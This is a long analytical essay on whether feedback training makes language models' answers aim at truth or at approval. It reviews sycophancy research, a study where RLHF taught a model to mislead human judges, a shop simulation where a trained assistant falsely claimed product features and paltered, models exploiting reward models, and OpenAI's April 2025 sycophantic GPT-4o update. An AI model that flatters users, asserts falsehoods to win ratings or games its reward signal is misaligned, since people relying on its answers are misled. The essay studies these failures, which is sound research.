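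Suppose a rater values truth at 3 and reassurance at 1, so a reassuring falsehood is worth 1 to her and an unwelcome truth is worth 3. If she is 80% confident in the falsehood, which sounds familiar, and 60% confident in the truth, which doesn't, she will score the falsehood at 3 × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4 and the truth at 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Her feedback then favours the falsehood, even though she values truth three times as much as reassurance.

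### Rewarding what raters like

Even raters who would never knowingly choose a false answer may choose one they like if they don't notice the error. Suppose the woman's painkiller is dangerous with alcohol, and a model offers raters two answers to her question, "Yes, a glass or two is fine" and "No, even one glass could harm your liver." Suppose also that raters choose the true answer whenever they spot the error in the false one, and otherwise choose the false one because it is more agreeable. If they spot the error 40% of the time, the false answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and its reward is higher by log (0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

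More generally, if raters spot the error with probability d, the false answer's advantage in reward is:

log [(1 − d) / d]

This is positive when d is below 50% and negative above it, so the true answer gets the higher reward only if raters spot the error more than half the time. The table gives the result for several detection rates. Its last column assumes that β is 0.1, that the model initially gave each answer half the time, and that training continues until it reaches the maximum.

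| Raters spot the error | False answer wins | False answer's advantage in reward | Trained model gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 49% | 51% | 0.04 | 60% |
| 51% | 49% | −0.04 | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | −2.20 | under 0.1% |

This training can also make a truthful model give mostly false answers. If the model gave the true answer 90% of the time beforehand, and raters spot the error 40% of the time, it ends up giving the false answer about 86% of the time.

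The example is the worst case for the true answer, because everyone who misses the error chooses the false one. If only three-quarters of them did, the false answer would win 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of the comparisons, and the true answer would get the higher reward. The true answer would then win as long as more than a third of raters detected the error. If the two answers were equally agreeable, and people who missed the error chose at random, the true answer would win if any raters detected it. Few people mind whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, so a handful of careful raters could be enough to favour the correct answer. A handful would not be enough where people badly want a particular answer, such as that their business plan is good or that they can drink with their medicine.

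Detection also depends on how an answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used language models to produce answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people thought they saw. They also found that overall preference scores cover many kinds of error fairly well but give too little weight to factual accuracy. If a confident tone lowered detection from 60% to 40% in the painkiller example, the same false claim would go from a disadvantage of 0.41 to an advantage of 0.41.

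*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that human feedback makes models structurally indifferent to truth. For example, a chatbot asked when a parcel will arrive might answer "within 3–5 business days" although it has no access to the shipping records. DeVilling thinks models do this because raters reward complete, confident answers and penalise "I don't know." DeVilling compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The model need not intend to deceive, since the indifference lies in what training rewards.

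The parcel example supports DeVilling, because a rater can't find out when an imaginary parcel will arrive. The chance of detection is close to zero, so a confident guess will beat an honest refusal nearly every time. But DeVilling's more general claim, that truth has no effect on the reward, doesn't follow. In the painkiller example, the false answer would have won every comparison if it had been true, and it loses 40% of them because it is false. DeVilling cites a study by Ayers and colleagues in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to those of physicians for their quality and empathy, but nobody separately assessed whether the replies were accurate. The study shows how easily a preference can leave accuracy out, but not that the evaluators would have preferred the chatbot's errors if they had known about them.

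### Is fine-tuning too marginal?

Grindrod doubts the case for truth for a different reason. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, he argues that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if such a procedure made the difference between internal states that are about the world and states that are not. He says fine-tuning isn't why language models are so impressive. GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models at many tasks, and people who used it as a chatbot before any fine-tuning could see how capable it was.

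Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that Grindrod conflates what makes a model impressive with what gives its states their functions. The two need not be the same, since some very simple animals have internal states that are about the world, and some very capable systems might have none. This seems right about proper functions in general. For example, a locksmith who cuts a key removes only a gram or two of metal, and almost everything that makes the key strong and durable was there already, but the cuts explain why it opens one particular door.

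The objection also assumes that the later stages of training only make minor improvements to an already capable model, which is harder to believe of the models of 2025 and 2026 than it was in 2023. In their 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do. Instella-MoE, for example, went through several separate stages of training after it had learned to predict text.

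This is weaker evidence for the importance of human feedback than it may seem, though, because much of the newer training, such as training with correctness rewards, doesn't depend on what raters prefer. If training of that kind produced most of the later improvement, human preferences might still be marginal even though post-training as a whole no longer is.

A narrower version of Grindrod's worry therefore remains. Human feedback can give a model's answers the function of informing only if it helps explain why the model gives them. Suppose a base model already says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and no rater compares two answers about Australia. Human feedback may have made the reply more polite, but it does little to explain why the reply names the right city. It explains more if raters did compare such answers and would have trained the model out of saying "Canberra" if they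 had disliked it. Feedback can matter even when it leaves an answer unchanged, because Graham's definition concerns why a thing persists.

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate why this history matters with two models that have the same weights. One went through next-token training and then human feedback, while the other reached those weights by coincidence through next-token training alone. The models would give the same answers to every question, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that any functions due to human feedback belong only to the model that received it.

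### Flies, specks and what raters judge to be true

An older version of this dispute in philosophy is about whether a frog's eye is for detecting flies or for detecting small dark specks. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond most of these are flies, but in a laboratory it will also snap at pellets. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle the matter. If every speck in the pond is a fly, then a frog that catches flies and a frog that catches specks eat equally well and leave equally many young.

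Millikan starts from what the frog does with its catch. Catching specks helped the frog's ancestors only when the specks were food, so the system is for catching food. Karen Neander gave more weight to how the frog's visual system works. Its cells respond to size, darkness and movement, and she argued that its states represent those features.

The puzzle seems to carry over to human feedback, with "true" in place of "fly" and "judged true" in place of "speck". If raters never made mistakes, every answer they judged true would be true, and it would be hard to say which property training selected for. But a model that gives a convincing false answer gets the full reward, whereas a frog that swallows a pellet gets no nourishment. Millikan takes the function of the frog's response to be getting food, because only food nourished its ancestors. The same reasoning seems to make getting approval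 the function of a model's answers, because approval is what changed the weights.

Neander's approach might lead even further from the truth. The language model's answers usually go to the reward model, which responds to features of the text that have gone with approval in the past. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison 2024). He added that developers can't run this kind of training for very long, because the language model learns to exploit the reward model. An answer can then get a high reward even if it is false and no person would like it.

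Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a similar problem about what a model's internal states represent. Rats have brain cells that are active in particular places, and the connections between these cells mirror the layout of those places. On several theories, the cells count as a map because the rat uses this match to find short routes. But Williams warns that a match with one thing may be a by-product of a match with something else, which explains the system's success more directly. Similarly, a chatbot's answers might match the facts only because they match raters' beliefs, which are usually true.

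Williams's test for human feedback is whether an answer's semantic faults, such as its being false, themselves caused the change in the model. Three raters might respond differently to the false answer about the painkiller. One rejects it because the drug's label contradicts it, another rejects it because the grammar is clumsy, and the third accepts it because it is reassuring. The answer's falsity helped to cause the change only in the first rater's case. It was still a cause even though it worked through her judgement, just as a fly nourishes a frog even though it does so through the frog's stomach.

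Rewards always go through somebody's judgement, but they can still depend on the truth if that judgement does. When raters assess a claim about a drug, their judgement depends on the drug itself if they check its label and the label is right, but not if they go by the claim's tone.

Passing Williams's test in some comparisons may not be enough to make the model truthful. Suppose raters compare the answers "safe" and "not safe" for two drugs, one that is safe with alcohol and one that is dangerous with it. For the safe drug, "safe" is true and welcome, and it wins 95% of the comparisons. For the dangerous drug, raters spot the error 40% of the time, so "safe" wins 60%. Its falsity does make a difference, reducing its reward advantage from about 2.94 to 0.41. But "safe" still has the higher reward for both drugs, so training pushes the model to call both safe. If raters spotted the error 80%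 of the time, "safe" would win only 20% of the comparisons for the dangerous drug, and training would push the model to give a different answer for each drug.

This suggests asking whether training would have favoured the opposite answer if the facts had been the opposite, which is a stricter test than asking whether falsity ever lowers the reward. If it would have, the truth of the answer helps explain why the model gives it, and there is a good case that training selected for truth. If training would have favoured the same answer regardless, the answer is explained by approval and not by its truth. The result can vary by subject within the same model. For example, training might have selected for truth in answers about capital cities but for approval in answers about business plans.

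Developers could test whether feedback selects for truth by showing raters pairs of answers that differ in a single fact, where the developers know which answer is correct, and checking whether the raters prefer it. If they regularly dropped raters who failed such checks, or gave them better sources, then false answers that people believed would stop being rewarded in the long run, just as eating pellets never benefited frogs. The accuracy of the raters' judgements would then help explain why those judgements continued to shape the model.

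Lang and Forré propose a different correction, which is to model what evaluators believe. If an evaluator approves of the robot hand because she thinks it has grasped the ball, her approval is evidence that she values grasping, and developers could reward grasping from then on. Likewise, an evaluator who prefers a false answer because she thinks it is true has shown that she values truth, and developers could reward true answers. But it is hard to know what she believed, and Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary proposal for modeling beliefs in practice.

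Training can also compare answers without human raters. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes a method in which a program estimates how truthful the claims in each answer are, either by checking them against reference texts or by using a model's own confidence in them. The answer with the higher average score is preferred, and training then proceeds by direct preference optimisation as usual. An agreeable tone gives an answer no advantage unless it affects the estimate. But a version of the frog's puzzle remains, because a false claim that agrees with a mistaken reference text raises an answer's score just as a true claim would.

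## What has feedback training done to truthfulness in experiments?

Human feedback can favour truth or approval, depending partly on how often raters prefer a true answer to a pleasing one. Researchers have counted these preferences in comparisons that developers had already collected. They have also trained models on different rewards and measured how the answers changed. Many of these experiments concern sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

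### What raters prefer

Early chatbots were sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five of them factual questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when users suggested a wrong answer in advance, even though they said they weren't sure of it.

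To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters preferred truthful answers. They also preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs and preferences, and this match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

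An answer can be truthful and still agree with the user, as when the user rightly says that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries.

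The gap was often large where agreement was appropriate. For accurate factual claims, it was a little over 14 points in both the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data. For mistaken claims about moral and personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and Anthropic's raters by 3.4, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a general preference for flattery is weak. Even a weak preference could matter, though, because training can turn it into a nearly constant habit. In the Anthropic data, when two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right might learn to agree with users in general, even if its answers were rewarded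 for being true.

Sharma and colleagues also tested choices between truth and flattery directly, using 266 common misconceptions. They gave the reward model from Claude 2's training a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception and a truthful one that corrected it. The agreeable answer scored higher 95% of the time when the correction was brief and unexplained. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but for the most difficult misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. People who couldn't look anything up also usually chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

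These figures probably overstate how often ordinary training favours flattery over truth. The researchers generated 4,096 agreeable answers to each misconception and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest, so the truthful answer was compared with an unusually persuasive false one. But the effect of difficulty is what we would expect if raters prefer the truth when they can recognise it.

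### Convincing answers and correct ones

Comparisons show what training rewards, but not what a model learns from them. Sharma and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when they instead used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The effect therefore depended on how they used the reward model as well as on what it favoured.

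A later experiment seemed to give a clearer result. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. In one version, they used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, with the story in front of them.

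After training, the share of the model's answers that people approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although the model was hardly more accurate than before. On questions that it got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model's made-up evidence was more convincing, and its arguments contained fewer contradictions. In a similar experiment with computer programs, the share of faulty programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

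Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the experiment, which appears to show a model learning to win approval instead of learning to be right. The training code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't receive the stories, so it could reward an answer for sounding well argued but couldn't check whether the story supported it.

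Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer Llama model, and instructions to reason before answering. This time, training raised accuracy from 49%, roughly chance, to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the trained model did little better than chance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from access to the full stories.

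The replication repeated only one of the three original set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human judges, so Wen and colleagues may well be right that people found the original model's wrong answers more convincing. But we can't blame human preferences for a failure to reward true answers when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was available, training with a reward model based on general preferences made the model much more accurate, even though the reward model hadn't been trained specifically to recognise correct answers about stories.

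Preference training doesn't always have this effect. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), direct preference optimisation lowered a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50% to 47.2%, but adding labels for factual correctness to the comparisons raised it to 58.5%. Preference training without the labels did improve a version of the model that had been fine-tuned on factually correct examples, from 39.3% to 45.2%. So whether such training improves accuracy depends partly on the model it starts from.

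### A shop where customers can't check

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, came closer to testing what training would have favoured if the facts had been different. In their imaginary online shop, an AI assistant has information about the products, while the customer sees only the prices. The researchers picked the cheapest product and varied the assistant's information about a feature the customer wanted. If the customer wanted a phone that supports 5G, for example, the information might list 5G as present, list it as absent, or not mention it.

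The table shows how often a small Llama model told the customer that the product had the feature, before and after human feedback training aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction.

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

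Before training, the assistant usually gave a different answer when the facts were different. Afterwards, it usually said that the product had the feature whether or not it did. If half of the products have the feature, a customer who was told that a product had it could be 88% confident in the untrained assistant's claim, but only 59% confident in the trained assistant's. Someone who needs claims to be right 80% of the time, like the walker asking about the mountain hut, could have relied on the untrained assistant but should ignore the trained one.

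When the assistant said that a feature was absent, it would have been right about 94% of the time before training and 96% afterwards, but it said this much less often after training. Training weakened the connection between the facts and the assistant's claims but did not remove it. The assistant was still less likely to claim a feature that it knew was absent than one it knew was present.

The customers' satisfaction depended on what they heard about features they couldn't see, so training did little to reward the truth when it was disappointing. More than 80% of the trained assistant's answers got the highest possible rating. Liang and colleagues designed the shop to create a conflict between satisfaction and truth, and their results don't measure how often it arises in ordinary conversation.

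The trained assistant also did more of what Liang and colleagues call paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. For example, an assistant might say that an investment fund has had strong returns but not that it is very risky. Paltering was associated with worse purchases both before and after training, and the estimated harm nearly doubled after training. A test that only checks whether each statement is true would miss paltering. A true statement about the fund's returns doesn't inform the customer if it leaves her with a false belief about whether the fund is safe.

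The measurements of paltering are less certain than those in the table, because a language model identified the cases, and the people Liang and colleagues asked to do the same agreed very little with one another. The researchers also measured paltering and three other kinds of empty or misleading language in 2,400 scenarios with different AI assistants. Each became about 8% to 10% more common after training, compared with increases of 27% to 58% in the shop.

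### Agreement before preference training

Satisfaction ratings clearly changed the shop assistant, but they may not explain why chatbots are sycophantic in general. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this by measuring three small open models after each stage of training. In one test, they disputed the models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and recorded how often the models abandoned those answers. In another, they recorded how often the models agreed with opinions users had already stated, where 50% would be neutral.

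| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Gives up correct answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Gives up correct answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
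| Agrees with user's opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Agrees with user's opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

A further test covered personal advice, including replies to people whose behaviour an online community had judged to be wrong. Across the three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It made two of the models less likely to abandon a correct answer. The models' tendency to validate people who asked for advice mostly appeared earlier, during training on example answers.

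The stages before preference training had different effects. SmolLM3 gave up correct answers in 24.5% of cases after an intermediate stage that the table omits, and fine-tuning on examples more than doubled that rate. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions increased most after preference training, during a stage that used correctness rewards. Since those rewards don't depend on pleasing users, the increase looks like a side effect.

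Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and they argued that the training would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly discouraged it. If a model was already sycophantic before preference training, its own raters can't have caused that, but they may help explain why it stayed sycophantic. On Graham's definition, their approval could therefore matter even if it didn't start the sycophancy.

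Approval may also have influenced the example answers. Yang and colleagues point out that many came from larger models that had already been through preference training. A small model that copied those answers could inherit a habit that had spread because people liked it, even before anyone had rated its own answers. Yang and colleagues couldn't test this because the developers of the larger models haven't published enough detail. The three models in their study may also be too small for us to learn much from them about the leading chatbots.

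### Training for warmth

Models can also become less accurate without being rewarded for approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations so that they sounded warmer but kept the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and others with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the rewritten replies.

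The warmer models made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and 11.9 when the user said they felt sad. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warmer models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

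Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the new replies, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Warmth, or something that went with it, therefore probably caused the warm models' extra errors. Prompting models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

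The training consisted only of imitating the rewritten replies, so raters' approval didn't cause these errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation often go together in human writing. People soften bad news and avoid contradicting friends who are upset, so a model that learns to sound like a friend may learn to do these things too. The errors would then be a by-product of the warmth. If raters reward warmth in later training, they could encourage such errors even if they never prefer a false answer to an equally warm true one.

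In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rewards from a language model judge, rather than by imitating replies. They chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophantic answers. When the judge's instructions emphasised these values, the trained model agreed inappropriately with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played them down. Sycophancy also depended on the conversation, and this effect was larger. Across 14 models, putting a description of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points, without any further training.

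### Training for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied a reward that resembles informing more than approval does. Their reward model predicted how much a reply would change someone's political opinion, but it favoured changes in belief whether or not the claims behind them were true.

Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in conversations about 707 political issues. In one experiment, two Llama models generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model was used to select the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made the conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Because the method didn't change the Llama models' weights, the experiment shows which replies such a reward favours, but not what a model would learn from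 being trained on it.

Persuasion and accuracy don't always move in opposite directions. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, the models' claims became 4.89 points more accurate, but the models did not become detectably more persuasive.

The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the number of claims seems to have mattered more than their accuracy. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive conditions would produce conversations with an average of 22.1 factual claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. The person would hear about 15 accurate claims instead of 5, but also 6 to 7 inaccurate ones instead of about 1. Telling one model to make things up slightly increased its inaccurate claims but didn't make it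 more persuasive.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, because they believe the two versions are the same size. They couldn't see what that training rewarded, so we can't tell from this comparison whether rewarding user approval caused the difference.

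### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what it had changed in a later version of GPT-4o, which it released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI, this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI normally combines several rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the user ratings had probably contributed,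 because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the users' response was positive. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

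Users' approval thus influenced the update twice, first through the new reward and then through the decision to release the update. But OpenAI had made several changes at once and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings mattered. It also didn't report whether the new version gave more false answers to factual questions. If OpenAI's primary reward signal really had been restraining sycophancy, the training of earlier versions had not simply favoured whatever users liked.

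### Does the model still track the truth?

Training might make a model give false answers by destroying the information it needs for true ones. Or it might leave that information intact but change how the model answers, so that the model no longer uses it, much as a hotel receptionist might read the forecast every morning and still promise every guest sunshine.

Some evidence for this comes from asking the same model in different ways. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that all five of their chatbots could attribute to the right poet, then asked for an analysis of each poem in a prompt that named the wrong poet. The chatbots often repeated the mistake, for example by discussing John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse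 on the knowledge test.

Liang and colleagues tried to measure the gap between what a model believes and what it claims. They asked their models multiple-choice questions about whether statements were true, and treated the probability of the answer "true" as the model's belief. They then calculated the correlation, r, between these beliefs and the claims that the model made to customers. Their "bullshit index" is:

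1 − |r|

The index is 0 if a model's claims depend perfectly on its beliefs and 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, since its claims would still depend on its beliefs. After human feedback training, the index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew, rather than much more confused about the products.

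What they call a belief is itself one of the model's answers, given in multiple-choice format. The result therefore shows that the model's multiple-choice answers no longer matched its claims to customers, which is important whether or not either expresses a belief. To avoid relying on answers, other researchers use probes, which are simple statistical programs used to estimate, from the numbers a model computes internally, whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying.

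Experiments with probes suggest that later training changes how models represent sycophantic falsehoods. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on a Llama chat model with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on one of five kinds of true and false statement worked well on the others, but a probe trained on sycophantic lies did not. Base models represented sycophantic lies and other falsehoods much more similarly. Even in the chat model, a probe trained on all the kinds of statement together worked well on all of them, so some general indication of truth had survived the later training.

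Models may differ in how they represent sycophancy, too. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that probes could reliably distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic states in two models, one from Google and one from Meta. In the Google model, probes trained on sycophancy about facts worked almost as well on sycophancy about opinions, and vice versa. In the Meta model, probes trained on one kind did much worse on the other. A model that has learned not to flatter people's opinions may therefore still give in to their factual mistakes.

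Researchers often train a probe on cases in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer is then always the one the model is supposed to give, so the probe could have learned to recognise either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe can mistake false answers for true ones, and vice versa, when the task calls for deception, even though the true answer can still be recovered from the model's internal states. The paper doesn't conclude that the model believes or uses that answer, and being able to recover it doesn't show that the model does.

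Wen and colleagues tried a probe that was almost perfect at detecting when another model, deliberately trained to write flawed programs, was doing so. On their own trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. They took this to mean that unintended misleading behaviour may be harder to detect than behaviour researchers create deliberately. Their model may also have had no internal record of which outputs were wrong, especially since the training code had so often cut off information the model needed.

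The evidence that training left knowledge intact is therefore strongest where the model clearly had the knowledge before training, as with the poems and the shop products. It is much weaker for difficult questions that the model may never have been able to answer.

### Which function fits the results?

The accuracy gains in Chandna and colleagues' experiment fit the view that the model's assertions have the function of informing but sometimes fail to perform it. The reward model favoured correct answers more reliably once it could compare them with the stories, and it would presumably have favoured different answers if the stories had been different. The trained model still got 28% of the questions wrong, but assertions can have a function even if they fail to perform it that often. Two of Yang and colleagues' models became less likely to abandon correct answers, and these smaller improvements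 also fit this view.

The shop results fit the view that the assistant's assertions have the function of winning approval. Falsely telling a customer that a phone supports 5G could earn the same high rating as a true claim, so it wasn't a failure by the standard that shaped the assistant. Approval also seems to explain some of what happened to GPT-4o, though OpenAI's account doesn't settle how much. Wen and colleagues' original results fit this function too, but the reward model used in that training could not have rewarded the truth.

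Other results fit both functions. Raters prefer answers that agree with users who are right, which could encourage either truth or agreement. A model's knowledge of the truth also fits both, because the model needs it to inform people but could also use it to avoid falsehoods they are likely to notice. The experiments on warmth and persuasion don't fit either function neatly, because the warmth training involved only imitating a style and the persuasion training rewarded changing people's minds.

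The contrast between the stories and the shop also fits the idea that the same model's answers could have the function of informing people on some subjects and of pleasing them on others.

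## Can training reward truth itself?

Developers can use correctness rewards instead of relying on what raters notice or like. For instance, they can compare the answer about the painkiller with the drug's label. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has become the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

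### What the checks cover

An early approach was to reward groundedness. Google trained its 2022 chatbot LaMDA partly on whether known sources supported its claims. This kind of check compares a claim with a document, so if a painkiller's label is five years out of date, the reward favours outdated advice. A model can also pick a bad source that supports its claim, unless someone checks the source too.

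Mathematics and programming allow a stricter check. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. A program that compares the two letter by letter may reject a correct answer that is worded differently. For code, developers run tests instead, but code that passes every test may still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

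A long answer about a drug's side effects has no single reference answer. Automated fact-checking therefore splits it into separate claims and checks each one, as in the factuality training that compared claims with reference texts. If developers score an answer by the share of its claims that are true, the reward favours answers that say little. An answer with three safe claims, all true, scores 100%, while one with eighteen true claims and two false ones scores 90%.

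Another kind of reward scores the confidence stated in the model's answer. An answer marked "90% sure" earns more reward than one marked "50% sure" if it is right, and less if it is wrong. Developers still need to know the correct answer, but they use it to check the stated confidence as well as the claim.

All these rewards can favour the opposite answer when the facts are the opposite, which human feedback often fails to do. If the drug were safe, the accurate label would be "safe", and the reward would change accordingly. This is good reason to think that training selects for truth wherever the label, answer key or test follows the facts, and so that it can give assertions Butlin and Viebahn's descriptive function. It doesn't show how often the resulting answers will be true, or whether anyone will learn from them.

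### Why prediction leaves falsehoods behind

Training with correctness rewards usually starts from a model that has already learned to predict text, and that earlier training itself causes some falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

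People often blame such errors on mistakes in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that prediction would produce them even if the text contained no mistakes, by comparing writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose we mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of random falsehoods, and use the model to sort them. We accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. The theorem relates the model's errors in writing to its errors in sorting:

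error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of erroneous ones, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual share of the text. Next-token training tends to keep δ small. V/E is also small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where one date is correct and 364 are wrong.

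The factor of 2 arises because falsehoods make up half the mixture, so each one accounts for 1/(2E) of it. The sorter wrongly accepts a falsehood only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, which means the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the mixture. If the sorter wrongly rejects a true statement, the model has given it too little probability. Because the model's probabilities match the text overall, most of the missing probability must go to falsehoods.

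This explains why models rarely misspell words but often invent birthdays. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, whereas nothing else about a person reveals their date of birth. Kalai and colleagues use the number of such facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many the model is missing. Similarly, if 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is slightly lower, at about 18% with 100 million training examples and δ near zero.

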